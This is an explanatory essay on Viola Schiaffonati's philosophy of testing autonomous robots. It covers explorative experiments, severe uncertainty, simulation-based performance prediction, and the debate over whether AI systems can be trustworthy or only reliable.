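# Viola Schiaffonati on what evidence can justify trust in autonomous systems

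## Who is Viola Schiaffonati, and why does she think autonomous systems are hard to predict?

Viola Schiaffonati is a philosopher of science and technology. She is full professor of Logic and Philosophy of Science in the Department of Electronics, Information and Bioengineering at Politecnico di Milano and chairs the university's research ethics board, according to her university page, *SCHIAFFONATI VIOLA*. She studied philosophy in Milan and received her doctorate in philosophy of science from Genoa in 2004. By then, going by the dates in her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), she had spent five years in the Politecnico's Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory. She wrote many of her papers with the roboticist Francesco Amigoni, including a 2009 comparison of experiments in robotics and in science (also with Reggiani) and *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics* (2016). On her own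 she wrote a 2016 article on what counts as an experiment in computing, the Italian book *Robot, Computer ed Esperimenti* (2020) and a 2022 article on prediction in robotics. Since 2023 she has also published on trust and risk in AI with the philosophers Giacomo Zanotti, Daniele Chiffi and Mattia Petrolo.

Schiaffonati studies the testing of autonomous systems, meaning robots and AI systems that operate without continuous human control. She treats them as technical artefacts, which people build to fulfil a function, so a robot can be good or bad at its job, unlike an electron. Natural scientists find out how things behave through controlled experiments, in which they select and vary the relevant factors and exclude the others. Schiaffonati thinks this model fits robots poorly, and she calls the looser testing that engineers often do instead "explorative experiments".

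The difference matters for trust. Reliability is how dependably a system does its task under stated conditions. Trustworthiness, as she and her co-authors use the word, adds ethically relevant features such as fairness and human oversight. Assurance means using evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that confidence without some ability to predict what the system will do, and she doubts that we have that ability.

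### Risk and severe uncertainty

Somebody who bets on a fair die does not know how it will land, but does know the six possible outcomes and the chance of each. Philosophers of risk use "risk" only for cases like this. Severe uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that nobody can meaningfully express in probabilities. *Introduction* (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi 2022), which opens the journal issue containing Schiaffonati's article, illustrates it with John Maynard Keynes's remark about the price of copper twenty years ahead: "We simply do not know." It defines uncertainty as severe when at least one of these is unknown or unclear: the right model of how a system's variables relate, the probability distribution to put on them, the right theory of rational choice or of knowledge, and the ethical questions the situation raises.

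Uncertainty is severe only when any estimate of probability, even a range, would be made up. An engineer who can say only that a robot will fail between 5 and 20 per cent of the time is still quantifying the uncertainty. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, count probability intervals, imprecise probabilities and fuzzy logic among the tools for such cases.

### The argument of 2022

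Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, an article in the journal *Perspectives on Science*, argues that the designers of autonomous robots often cannot fully predict how their robots will behave. She attributes this to the complexity of the robots and to their interaction with an environment that the designers do not know beforehand. She grants that all complex programs are unpredictable to some degree, but argues that with autonomous robots the problem is already present at the design stage.

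Schiaffonati gives the example of a robot that has to get from A to B past obstacles that its designers did not model, such as round ones. It may choose the wrong way to deal with an obstacle, choose well but steer badly, or fail to carry out a planned movement. Ordinary software testing will catch some of these errors. The rest depend on what happens to be in the room, so she calls the difficulty "intrinsic to the context" and more than a gap in engineering knowledge. She contrasts such cases with industrial settings, where people control the sources of uncertainty. This contrast may overstate how predictable factories are. The US standards agency NIST has a project on assembly work, *Performance Assessment Framework for Robotic Systems*, and it calls accurate prediction technically hard there too, because perception, mobility and dexterity interact in ways that nobody has modelled.

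Schiaffonati thinks machine learning makes autonomous systems even harder to predict. In the older way of building AI, the designer wrote the model. For a chess program, the designer represented the pieces and legal moves, the program searched through sequences of moves, and the designer then looked at the games and adjusted, for example, how the program scored an unfinished position. With machine learning, the designer picks only a family of models, such as neural networks, and an algorithm sets the details from data. If the result is disappointing, the designer has no particular line to correct and mostly tries another family. Her example is a set of networks that let a vehicle recognise places. Networks that had learned to categorise scenes did better than networks that had learned to recognise objects, and the researchers discovered this only by running the experiment.

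This step has a gap, because a designer can predict how well a model will perform without understanding it. Even a designer who cannot interpret any of a network's weights can test it on new examples and estimate its error rate. The estimate will hold as long as the world resembles those examples. So the argument depends mostly on the environment, and on whether tests can represent it.

Schiaffonati considers the usual substitutes for experimenting in the real setting. Trial and error is impractical for a flying robot, which cannot survive many collisions. Simulation avoids the collisions, but roboticists take the gap between simulation and reality very seriously, and they often cannot explain why a simulated result carries over when it does. Laboratory tests have a similar weakness, because engineers tend to collect training data in places tidier than those where the robot will work. She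 concludes that it is "almost impossible", even for designers, to predict what will happen in a new setting without experimenting there, even when the setting differs only slightly.

Later figures support her view that a change of setting can make a system perform worse. In the three simulated tasks of *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), when conditions moved outside the familiar range, success fell from 89 to 57 per cent in sorting, from 60 to 36 per cent in stacking and from 40 to 29 per cent in pushing.

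The article's main example is a rescue. Gas has leaked in a building, and a team of robots must explore it and send the human rescuers a map showing where the victims are. The robots can have long-range sensors and an extended communication range, but then they are very slow, or they can have short-range sensors and a limited communication range and move faster. One can imagine buildings that favour each kind. In a large open hall, a slow robot could scan most of the floor from a few positions, but in a cluster of small offices, walls would block its sensors and speed would matter more. Fallen ceilings could make the hall more like the offices. In 2022 Schiaffonati held that nobody could choose between the two kinds before deploying them, because no framework existed for predicting which would do better.

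### How far prediction has come

She allowed for exceptions, citing a 2018 workshop paper by Amigoni, Castelli, Bonsignorio and Luperto on predicting a robot's performance in a setting where it has not yet operated. She judged that such attempts were "only at the beginning".

Three of those four, Luperto, Castelli and Amigoni, had by then gone further in *Predicting Performance of SLAM Algorithms* (2021), which deals with simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), the task of mapping an unknown place while keeping track of one's own position in it. They ran a simulated robot through 100 indoor environments, about 36 times each, and recorded how far its estimated path strayed from the true one. From each floor plan they also computed the network of routes that keep as far as possible from the walls, and the distance a robot would have to travel along it to see the whole building. A straight-line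 model based on that distance alone accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in average position error between buildings. The model predicted an error of 11.1 centimetres for a real robot in a hall at the Politecnico, and the measured error was 8.6 centimetres.

That is a real forecast for an untried place, published a year before the "almost impossible" sentence, but the method is not reliably accurate. In the same hall, the predicted rotation error was less than a third of the measured one. For a robot with a much narrower field of view in a furnished industrial hall, the model predicted an error of 13.8 centimetres, while the measured error was 26.7. Luperto and colleagues accept that a very different sensor needs new training data.

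The method could partly settle the gas-leak problem. Someone could simulate both configurations on a hundred floor plans and compare the predictions for the building at hand, and Luperto and colleagues do propose using their method to choose sensors and configurations. But it predicts how accurately a robot tracks its position, not how soon it finds people, and it needs a floor plan, which the damage may have made inaccurate. They also discarded and repeated every run in which the robot got stuck or the exploration software failed, so the predictions cover only completed runs and leave out the failures a rescue team would worry about most.

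More recent work mostly concerns robot arms controlled by a learned policy, the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted a video generator to produce the frames that would follow from a picture of a scene and the robot's next poses. The policy uses the generated frames to choose its next movements, which the generator uses to produce more frames, and a person watches the resulting eight seconds and marks success or failure. The team edited the starting picture to add an unfamiliar object to handle, a coloured cloth as background or a soft toy as a distraction, and then built the same scenes for real. The whole study took more than 1,600 real trials. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes correlated at 0.86,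 where 1 would be a perfect straight line, and the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would be the hardest change. The correlation covers only a handful of conditions, so it deserves some caution. The team also found hazards in the simulations and reproduced them with props, including a gripper that touched a person's hand on its way to a red block.

The predictions were made without using a robot and covered scenes the policy had not encountered, yet they were good enough to be useful. The 2022 sentence therefore needs to be qualified.

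The correlations have since risen. Predicted and real success rates correlate at 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026), whose model learns from a robot's own undirected play, and at 0.91 in *WorldComposer* (2026), which tests four policies in simulated variants of real scenes. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) has the highest correlation, 0.983 over 540 evaluations of six policies, but it should be given less weight because the model receives the policy's sequence of actions along with the first image. If those actions come from runs on the real robot, as the matched design suggests, the model is reconstructing an outcome more than forecasting one.

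Simulated success rates can also correlate closely with real ones and still be far off. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case, although the comparison between policies held up. The DeepMind predictions were also too low. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), earlier video models erred in the other direction by showing robots completing grasps that had failed. The new model in that paper cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than real robots. Because some systems underestimate success and others overestimate it, no standard correction will remove the bias.

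These methods are good at ranking, which is what the gas-leak team needs, because it only wants to know which configuration is better. But someone deciding whether a robot may work near people needs to know how often it fails. A forecast with an error of seven percentage points cannot distinguish a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts from one that fails once in twenty.

The tests also cover only conditions that the researchers chose. DeepMind's episodes last eight seconds at a table, and they include only changes that somebody thought of and could build. Schiaffonati's harder claim is about what designers have not thought of, the "unknown unknown" of a building after a disaster, and it is difficult to see how an experiment of this type could sample that. "Almost impossible" is now too strong for short tasks in scenes that someone can picture or simulate, but it still looks about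 right for a long mission in a wrecked building.

### Systems without a fixed use

Unlike a rescue robot, which has a known job, general-purpose AI can do many distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. Zanotti and colleagues extend the idea of severe uncertainty to these systems, with large language models as their main example. They argue that estimating a system's risk requires identifying its possible malfunctions and misuses, attaching probabilities where possible, and knowing who could be harmed and how badly. That may be feasible for a rule-based program in a controlled environment. With a general-purpose system, the first step fails because nobody can list the uses in advance, and so nobody can list the misuses or the people affected.

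This goes further than the robotics argument. An engineer judges a rescue robot against its function, which Schiaffonati defines by a task and an environment, and in the gas leak case only the environment is uncertain. For a language model the task is open as well, so engineers using the methods described above would not know what to simulate.

Some misuses are easy to foresee. Zanotti and colleagues observe that once a model can write code, someone may well trick it into writing malware, but they see no clear way to estimate the probability of this before the system is in large-scale use. After release, a developer can count attempts, which turns some of the severe uncertainty into ordinary risk. Zanotti and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the technology's novelty, which fades with time, and partly to its flexibility, which keeps allowing new uses that have no record. The philosopher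 Ibo van de Poel uses the term "experimental technology" for a technology with too little operating experience for anyone to assess its risks and benefits well. If novelty is the larger part of the problem, a developer can learn most of what matters through incremental introduction, which means putting the system into use in small monitored steps and revising it after each. If flexibility is the larger part, people will keep finding uses that the earlier steps didn't cover.

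## What can experiments show about an autonomous system, and what can they not show?

Designers who cannot fully predict what a robot will do have to run it and watch. How much they learn depends on how much of the situation they control. Suppose a robot seems to crash more often on wet floors. To find out whether the water is the cause, an experimenter would run the same robot over the same course wet and dry, with the same lighting, speed and battery charge. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, distinguishes control over the system itself, which has to stay the same until the experiment ends, from control over the conditions around it. The experimenter exercises both from outside the system but does not control the outcome, since otherwise the experiment would be pointless.

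### Where control breaks down

Schiaffonati thinks that roboticists often cannot work like this, mainly because of the environment. *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing* (Schiaffonati 2015, in print 2016) adds detail to the example of the robot and the round obstacle. The designers had planned only for obstacles with straight sides, and the wheels may also slip on a surface that nobody thought about.

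The problem with the example is that it already identifies the missing factor. Once a designer has thought of round obstacles, a technician can test cylinders of different widths in a laboratory and keep everything else the same. Kroes makes a related point about field trials, that an uncontrolled environment is not necessarily uncontrollable, because experimenters can often measure the interference and control some of it. But they cannot control factors that nobody has thought of. They therefore cannot control the environment as a whole, although they may be able to control any single feature that someone has identified.

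Schiaffonati also takes from Kroes the argument that the experimenter may be part of the system. Kroes is writing about socio-technical systems, which combine equipment with people, organisations and rules. Nobody adjusts a national electricity supply from outside, for example. Its operators may go on strike or refuse an instruction on moral grounds, and people redesign parts of it from within and may disagree about what belongs to it. Amigoni and Schiaffonati concede that a robot is not a system of this size, but they think it shares some of these features, because its performance depends on the people and objects around it. This is plausible for a robot that carries a table with a person, but much less so for one that sorts blocks in a laboratory, where a researcher can stand back and stop it.

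The people who test a robot are usually also the people who built it. Amigoni and Schiaffonati present this as part of the same breakdown of control, but it is a separate problem and easier to fix. Schiaffonati notes that experimenters in the natural sciences are supposed to be independent of what they study, so that their prejudices do less damage. A robot's designer, by contrast, wants it to work. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees illustrate the danger of wishful thinking with the French physicist René Blondlot, who announced in 1903 that he had discovered N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist.

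Schiaffonati says designers need to test their robots because the robots are so hard to predict. That is a good reason for somebody to test them, but it does not have to be the designer. Another team could run the trials, or outsiders could supply the standard for judging them. One group in her survey with Amigoni used outsiders' judgments to test a robot that followed directions outdoors. People separately pointed to the goal they would have chosen for each command, and the researchers compared the robot's choice with the majority's.

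### What roboticists do instead

The survey covers 11 papers that won prizes for cognitive robotics at two large conferences, ICRA and IROS, between 2010 and 2015. Amigoni and Schiaffonati sorted the experiments in them using a scheme by Matti Tedre, who had found that computer scientists use the word "experiment" for five different things:

- A feasibility experiment demonstrates that something can be done at all. One team showed that its system could encode the information a robot needs to pick up objects and put them elsewhere.
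- A trial experiment measures chosen aspects of performance in a laboratory. Another team ran ten trials to see how quickly a robot learned to help a person move a table.
- A field experiment makes such measurements outside the laboratory.
- A comparison experiment sets one solution against another, such as the table-moving robot with and without predictions of the person's movements.
- A controlled experiment allows people to generalise and predict from the result.

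Amigoni and Schiaffonati found it hard to identify any experiment that fully qualified as controlled. Their earlier reviews with colleagues had similar results. One covered ten years of mobile robotics papers at another conference, and Schiaffonati reports that none of the experiments deserved to be called "controlled".

Other parts of computing do better. Schiaffonati found some form of controlled experiment in more than a fifth of the 50 most cited papers from 2003 to 2012 in a journal of empirical software engineering. One team repeated an earlier study of whether standard design solutions make programs easier to maintain. They used 44 paid professionals from several companies instead of 29 volunteers from one organisation, and had them work in a real programming environment instead of with pen and paper.

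The robotics papers also contained tests with looser aims, which Amigoni and Schiaffonati group by purpose. Some tests help designers tune parameters. The builders of a robot that improvised jazz, for example, measured how loud its strikers sounded when activated for different lengths of time. Others confirm expectations, as when a team whose robot learned adjectives for how objects feel took a low score as support for its belief that the robot should combine several motions. Tests can also give insight into behaviour. The outdoor navigation team noticed that complex commands led the robot to the right goal more often than simple ones, because the complex ones were less ambiguous. Finally, some tests assess generality by taking a robot beyond the conditions its designers had in mind. One team gave a food-handling robot tofu, which it had not been trained on.

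The survey is thin support for a general account of robotics. It covers only 11 papers, all chosen by prize committees, and the two people who classified them were also proposing the new category. Amigoni and Schiaffonati say that the boundaries between the purposes are fuzzy. They add in a footnote that most of the papers only hint at the cycle of testing and redesign, and describe in detail only the final successful tests. They therefore had to infer much of the exploration, and a reader of those papers cannot tell how many failures came before the success.

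### What makes an experiment explorative

Amigoni and Schiaffonati define explorative experiments by four features:

- They test technical artefacts.
- They aim to refine an intervention step by step and to find its possibilities and limits, and not to test a general theory.
- They do not sharply separate designers from experimenters.
- The experimenters cannot fully control the relevant factors from the beginning, and gain part of that control only once the artefact is in its environment.

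It is not quite clear how this category relates to Tedre's five. In 2015 Schiaffonati added explorative experiments to his list as a sixth kind. A year later she and Amigoni called exploration a separate dimension, so that a comparison, for instance, can also be explorative. The later view suits the survey better, since they quote several papers under both schemes. But if the dimension is separate, a fully controlled experiment could also be explorative, which the last part of the definition rules out.

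Schiaffonati calls the late form of control "a posteriori". Unlike van de Poel, who counts some uncontrolled interventions as experiments, she counts none, because she thinks control is what separates experiments from other kinds of inquiry. In the obstacle example, the experimenters still choose the question, arrange the robot's behaviour for the test, and measure and analyse the results. If the wheels slip, they can account for this afterwards.

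However, measuring what happened is not enough to isolate a cause. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Intervention and experiment*, agrees that control is what makes a study an experiment, but argues that researchers can sometimes achieve it without physically manipulating anything. One of her examples is John Snow, who traced cholera in nineteenth-century London to contaminated water by mapping the affected households. His inference worked because a household's water supply did not depend on factors such as social class, so he could compare otherwise similar households. A robotics team could try something similar with its logs, but only if it had recorded conditions such as floor surface and lighting in successful runs as well as failures.

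Schiaffonati deliberately uses the word "explorative" rather than "exploratory". Steinle's 1997 article *Entering New Fields* describes exploratory experiments as ones that no specific theory drives, typically done when scientists have no theory or even no conceptual framework to work with. His case was early research on electromagnetism, where the aim was to find regularities in nature. The roboticists Schiaffonati writes about want to know whether a machine does its job, and she puts more weight on the complexity of the machine and its surroundings than on the role of theory. Amigoni and Schiaffonati point out that exploratory experiments in Steinle's sense can still be highly systematic, even without a theory to guide them.

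She also rejects "machine behaviour", an approach proposed by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues in 2019, which would study machines with the methods of the behavioural sciences, much as we study animals. Schiaffonati thinks engineering needs its own method because an engineer, unlike a biologist watching a fox, has to judge whether the robot did what it was designed to do. This is a real difference, but she does not show that behavioural methods would fail. A general-purpose AI system has no single function to judge it by, so observing what it does may be the only place to start.

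### How a practical test can justify a belief

Amigoni and Schiaffonati classify explorative experiments as a special kind of "directly action-guiding" experiment, a term from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Hansson (2015), in *Experiments*, sets two conditions for this kind of experiment. The experimenters must be looking for an outcome that people want, and they must try out something that people might later do outside the experiment to get it. A painkiller trial meets both conditions, as did the work of early Islamic glassmakers at Raqqa in Syria, who systematically varied the proportions of their ingredients. An epistemic experiment, by contrast, is meant to provide information about how the world works.

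In 2022 Schiaffonati wrote that the goal of explorative experiments is "not epistemic". This is awkward for anyone who wants to base trust on them, because justified trust requires justified beliefs. She adds in a footnote that every experiment has an epistemic component, but that it is not the primary one in explorative experiments. In 2015 she had called knowledge of the artefact's performance the "ultimate goal". The two statements are compatible only if "epistemic" has Hansson's narrow meaning. Someone testing a rescue robot learns something about the robot without looking for laws of nature. Hansson adds that, strictly speaking, he distinguishes two ways of interpreting an experiment, so a single trial could in principle serve both purposes.

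Hansson also explains that practical tests justify belief so directly because we find out whether doing X achieves Y by doing X and seeing whether Y occurs. We can find the faster of two kettles without a theory of heat by filling both with the same amount of water at the same temperature and starting them together. In the same way, a rescue team can send a robot through a building and count the victims it finds.

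Unlike the kettles, which will boil water tomorrow under much the same conditions, the robot will next work in a different building. Hansson's justification covers doing X again, so to apply the result to a new building, the team needs a reason to think the two buildings are alike in the ways that matter. Schiaffonati's central argument is that designers often do not know which ways matter.

### What a successful trial leaves open

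Trials are good for discovering things that nobody expected. Schiaffonati's example is the 2015 place-recognition study by Niko Sünderhauf and colleagues, in which some scene-trained networks did unexpectedly well. That result gives engineers a reason to prefer them to object-trained networks, and raises a new question about why they do better. It doesn't show how often a vehicle will mistake one street for another. Control is also fairly easy in this case, since researchers can run both sorts of network on the same images, so the study supports experimenting without a theory but not without control.

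A simple calculation, with illustrative figures that are not Schiaffonati's, shows how much a run of successes can prove. Suppose a robot fails in a proportion *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1 per cent, the chance of 299 clean runs would be 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent. After 299 clean runs, testers can therefore reject a failure rate of 1 per cent or more at the 95 per cent confidence level. To reject a rate of 0.1 per cent or more, they would need 2,995 clean runs.

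Suppose that a fifth of the cases the robot meets in real use involve something absent from the trials, such as smoke, and that it fails in 10 per cent of those. These cases alone produce an overall failure rate of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, which is twice the rate the testers thought they had ruled out. Another few thousand trials without smoke would not reveal the problem.

Trials in the real setting could reveal such failures. If the true failure rate were 2 per cent, 149 runs drawn at random from real cases would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. This is a strong argument for the field testing that Schiaffonati recommends. But a team cannot draw a random sample from disasters that have not happened yet. A real team also would not know that the missing cases made up a fifth of the total, so it would still face severe uncertainty.

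The calculation also assumes that the robot stays the same throughout, while explorative experimenters change it as they go. Kroes discusses "design experiments", which the political scientist Christopher Ansell describes as experiments in which practitioners become experimenters and keep refining the intervention. Amigoni and Schiaffonati's definition uses very similar wording. Kroes objects that if people redesign the system during the experiment, it is no longer clear what they are learning, or about what. In the example, 200 clean runs with an old version and 99 with a new one can't be counted as 299 runs of the same robot.

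Selective reporting makes this worse. A team might build one version after another, each with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, and publish only when a version gets through 299 runs without a failure. It would have about an even chance of succeeding within 14 versions, although none is better than the first. Someone who read only about the successful test could not tell how many versions had failed before it. The team could explore freely and still avoid this problem if it then froze the design, ran a fresh set of trials and reported how many versions came before.

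### Does "explorative" excuse poor method?

Amigoni and Schiaffonati recognise part of this problem at the end of their 2016 paper. They admit that explorative experiments have limited repeatability and reproducibility, which "could lead to over-optimistic interpretations of results", and say they will address the matter. This limitation is serious on Hansson's account, because he makes repeatability part of the definition of an experiment and argues that without it there is no evidence of any regularity. But he requires only that the set-up determine some aspects of the outcome. A robot that takes a different route every time could still meet this standard if its success rate stayed stable across series of runs.

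Schiaffonati's later writing does little to answer the worry. Neither her short paper *Experimenting with computing and in computing* nor the 2022 article returns to it. Schiaffonati (2018), in *Philosophy of Engineering and the Quest for a Novel Notion of Experimentation*, again describes explorative experiments as free of "the typical constraints of rigorous experimental methodologies". The 2022 article does call rigorous experimentation essential, criticizes roboticists for still doing too little testing in varied environments, and presents explorative experiments as an improvement on trial and error. But it has no rule about how many runs are enough, who should score them or which failures to publish, and without such rules it is hard to tell explorative experiments from trial and error. The ethical conditions it takes from van de Poel are mostly meant to protect people from harm, and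 a safe test can still give misleading results.

This could let roboticists excuse careless testing by calling it explorative. Schiaffonati suspects that controlled experiments are scarce in robotics more because of the nature of the field than because of its immaturity. Yet several of the shortcomings she lists have little to do with unpredictable environments, since a team can count its runs and report its failures even in a chaotic building. The mobile robotics papers rarely reported anomalies in performance, seldom used data from several environments and paid little attention to statistics.

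A practical aim does not lower the standard for experiments either. Many respectable experiments test no hypothesis, and *Engineering Laboratory Experiments* (2022) traces many types of them to the large industrial laboratories of the late nineteenth century. Hansson's standard example of action-guiding experiments is clinical trials, and he considers it a decisive step forward that a trial published in 1948 assigned patients to treatments at random. Roboticists who cannot control the conditions in a collapsed building can still randomise which robot goes in first and ask somebody else to score the result.

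## Does good performance in tests make a system trustworthy?

Suppose a rescue team freezes its robot's design, tests it in realistic conditions, has an outsider score the runs and gets good results. The team now has reason to rely on the robot, but whether it also has reason to trust the robot is a separate question. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2023) argue that good performance is necessary for trustworthiness but not enough.

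### What trust adds to reliance

Zanotti and colleagues use the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance, on which relying on something to do a task means acting on the supposition that it will do it. Drivers rely on seat belts in this sense. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else. Trustworthiness is whatever a person or thing must have for others to be justified in trusting it, and people can trust someone who lacks it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, mention a woman who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but she was not trustworthy.

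Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. On what Zanotti and colleagues call motivational accounts, it requires something about the motives or duties of the person we trust. Annette Baier, for instance, thought that trusting people means relying on their goodwill. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) supports this kind of view with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well, but only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him while the penalties last, but they have no reason to trust him, even though his record may look the same as that of an employer who respects them.

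### The charge of "conceptual nonsense"

Anyone who accepts a motivational account can argue as follows:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion is that "trustworthy" does not apply to AI systems at all, just as colour words do not apply to numbers, so AI systems are not untrustworthy in the way that liars and cheats are.

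The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which he had helped to write as a member of the expert group. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

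Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But Ryan argues that it can disappoint them but not betray them, because it feels nothing towards them and cannot bear responsibility. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI will help companies avoid blame. If a fault in a self-driving car's decision system causes a crash, the manufacturer should answer for it, however independently the car was operating. Ryan therefore wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

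Some philosophers dispute the second premise. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument by Starke and colleagues that AI systems have agency in a weak sense, like a Berlin key, which people can remove from the lock only after locking the door. That kind of agency seems too weak to refute the premise, since nobody would hold the key responsible for a burglary. Zanotti and colleagues accept the second premise for current systems but reject the first.

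### Trust as a judgement about performance

Epistemic accounts reject the first premise by leaving out motives and making trust depend only on evidence about how well something will perform. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò developed such an account for AI. On their account, doctors begin by checking a diagnostic system and adjusting their opinion of it, and they trust it once they stop checking and simply use its answers. Durán and Pozzi object that it is unclear why giving up the checks should turn reliance into something more. People rely on light switches for years without monitoring them, for example.

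Durán and several co-authors defend another account, computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process that produces it gives scientifically valid outputs more often than not, even if nobody can follow how it works. The evidence can come from technical performance, from the scientific knowledge that goes into the system and from debate among researchers. Durán and Pozzi give the example of BenevolentAI, whose system identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. After other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients, the BenevolentAI team became cautious about recommending it for them. This debate gave doctors better grounds for using the output, although it didn't show how the system had reached it.

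Zanotti and colleagues object that epistemic accounts reduce "trustworthy" to "reliable", and so leave out fairness and respect for people's autonomy. This objection is less damaging to computational reliabilism, because Durán and Pozzi present it as a theory of reliance and discuss separately what else trust requires.

Zanotti and colleagues doubt that examples can settle which account is right, since philosophers disagree even about which relationships count as trust. Instead, they use the *Ethics Guidelines* to work out what the notion of trustworthy AI is for. The guidelines have seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. Accuracy falls under only one of these, so Zanotti and colleagues conclude that the notion is meant to cover more than performance. This is a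 sensible way to choose a technical term, but it can't show that Metzinger was wrong, because he was criticising the guidelines' use of the word.

### A skin-cancer detector

Their main example is a program that distinguishes skin cancers from harmless marks. In tests, such programs do about as well as doctors and often better. But some do significantly worse on dark skin. It is also practically impossible to reconstruct how they classify a mark, and unclear who is responsible when they get it wrong.

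Better tests can reveal the worse results on dark skin. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of the test images show light skin, and that the program is correct on 92 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 90 per cent, which looks fine. The developers would see the problem if they had enough images of dark skin and reported the two groups separately. The problem is therefore partly a failure of reliability, so it is an imperfect example of what reliability leaves out.

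A hospital with the separate figures would still have to decide how to respond. It could wait until the program works equally well for everyone, but that would deny light-skinned patients a benefit they could have now. Or it could use the program only for light-skinned patients, who would then get better care than other patients.

Tests can also make a program less opaque. Durán and Pozzi describe a method that measures how much each input influences a result. In one case, a model had classed a young man from Vietnam as a low earner despite his large capital gains. The analysis traced this mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, not to his country of origin. But no such analysis can determine how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a program its doctors can understand.

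Philosophers also disagree about whether opacity matters once a system has a good record. Baron thinks people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, but Fan thinks opacity rules this out. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Even if Baron is right, Schiaffonati thinks designers often lack such a basis when a robot enters a new environment.

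No performance test, however, can settle who is responsible for the program's mistakes. Researchers could measure how often doctors overrule the program when it is wrong, and a hospital would want to know this. But even if the program missed only one cancer in a million, somebody would still have to decide whether its maker, the hospital or the doctor should answer for that one.

Sometimes good performance is irrelevant to whether a system should be trusted. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by features such as the curve of the mouth, reportedly with high accuracy. A judge who sentenced people on the basis of its classifications would violate their rights, however accurate the network was.

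On this view, experiments of the kind Schiaffonati describes can give grounds for thinking a system reliable, which is necessary for trust but not sufficient. Reliability isn't fully separate from ethics, though, because deciding how reliable a system must be depends partly on values. Zanotti and colleagues mention COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. If it overestimates the risk, someone may get too harsh a sentence, and if it underestimates the risk, others may be harmed. A test can measure both kinds of error, but someone has to judge how bad each is before calling the program reliable enough for a court.

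### How far trust in AI resembles trust in people

Zanotti and colleagues propose treating trust in AI and trust in people as two notions with a common core. They find three elements in both: the trusted person or system must be reliable, reliability is not enough, and trust gives a "nonepistemic guarantee" to someone who is vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome. By this they mean some assurance beyond evidence of good performance.

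They illustrate the guarantee with a person who climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie might get distracted, but has a moral obligation not to deliberately let the climber fall. For AI, they expect features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight to serve the same function as Jessie's obligation.

It is doubtful that AI systems can respond to being trusted. Jessie knows that the climber is depending on someone to hold the ladder, and can act on that knowledge. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues against trusting AI on this ground. It holds that trust helps people to overcome vulnerability, which requires the trusted party to be able to respond to that trust. On this view, institutions and animals might be able to do so, but narrow AI systems cannot. A patient who hears that the skin-cancer program is fair has learned something about how it treats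 different groups, and needs evidence for this as for any other fact. The people who built the program or chose to use it have the obligation closest to Jessie's.

Vulnerability does not separate trust from reliance either. Zanotti and colleagues consider simply adding ethical requirements to the notion of reliability, but reject this partly because they think reliability can hardly capture risk and vulnerability. Yet one of their own examples of reliance is a seat belt, and a driver in a crash is vulnerable. They also argue that AI differs from lifts and thermostats because it is more autonomous, more opaque and more often decisive in important matters. These differences are a good reason to demand more of AI, but they don't show that we have to demand trustworthiness.

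Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, trace the "conceptual nonsense" objection to two assumptions and argue that giving up either one answers it. The first is that trust in AI must follow the model of trust between people. Without it, only people need motives and obligations to count as trustworthy, and AI can have its own standard. The second is that people who call AI trustworthy mean it literally. Zanotti and colleagues had already suggested in a footnote to *Keep trusting!* that calling an AI system trustworthy may be literally false but apt as a metaphor, if the system shares enough features with trustworthy people.

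The metaphor reply concedes most of what Metzinger and Ryan wanted, since they were denying the literal claim. It also doesn't resolve Ryan's practical worry, because a metaphor can still lead patients to expect goodwill from a machine. The first reply is stronger, but it needs the common core to be substantial, and that core depends mostly on the doubtful guarantee.

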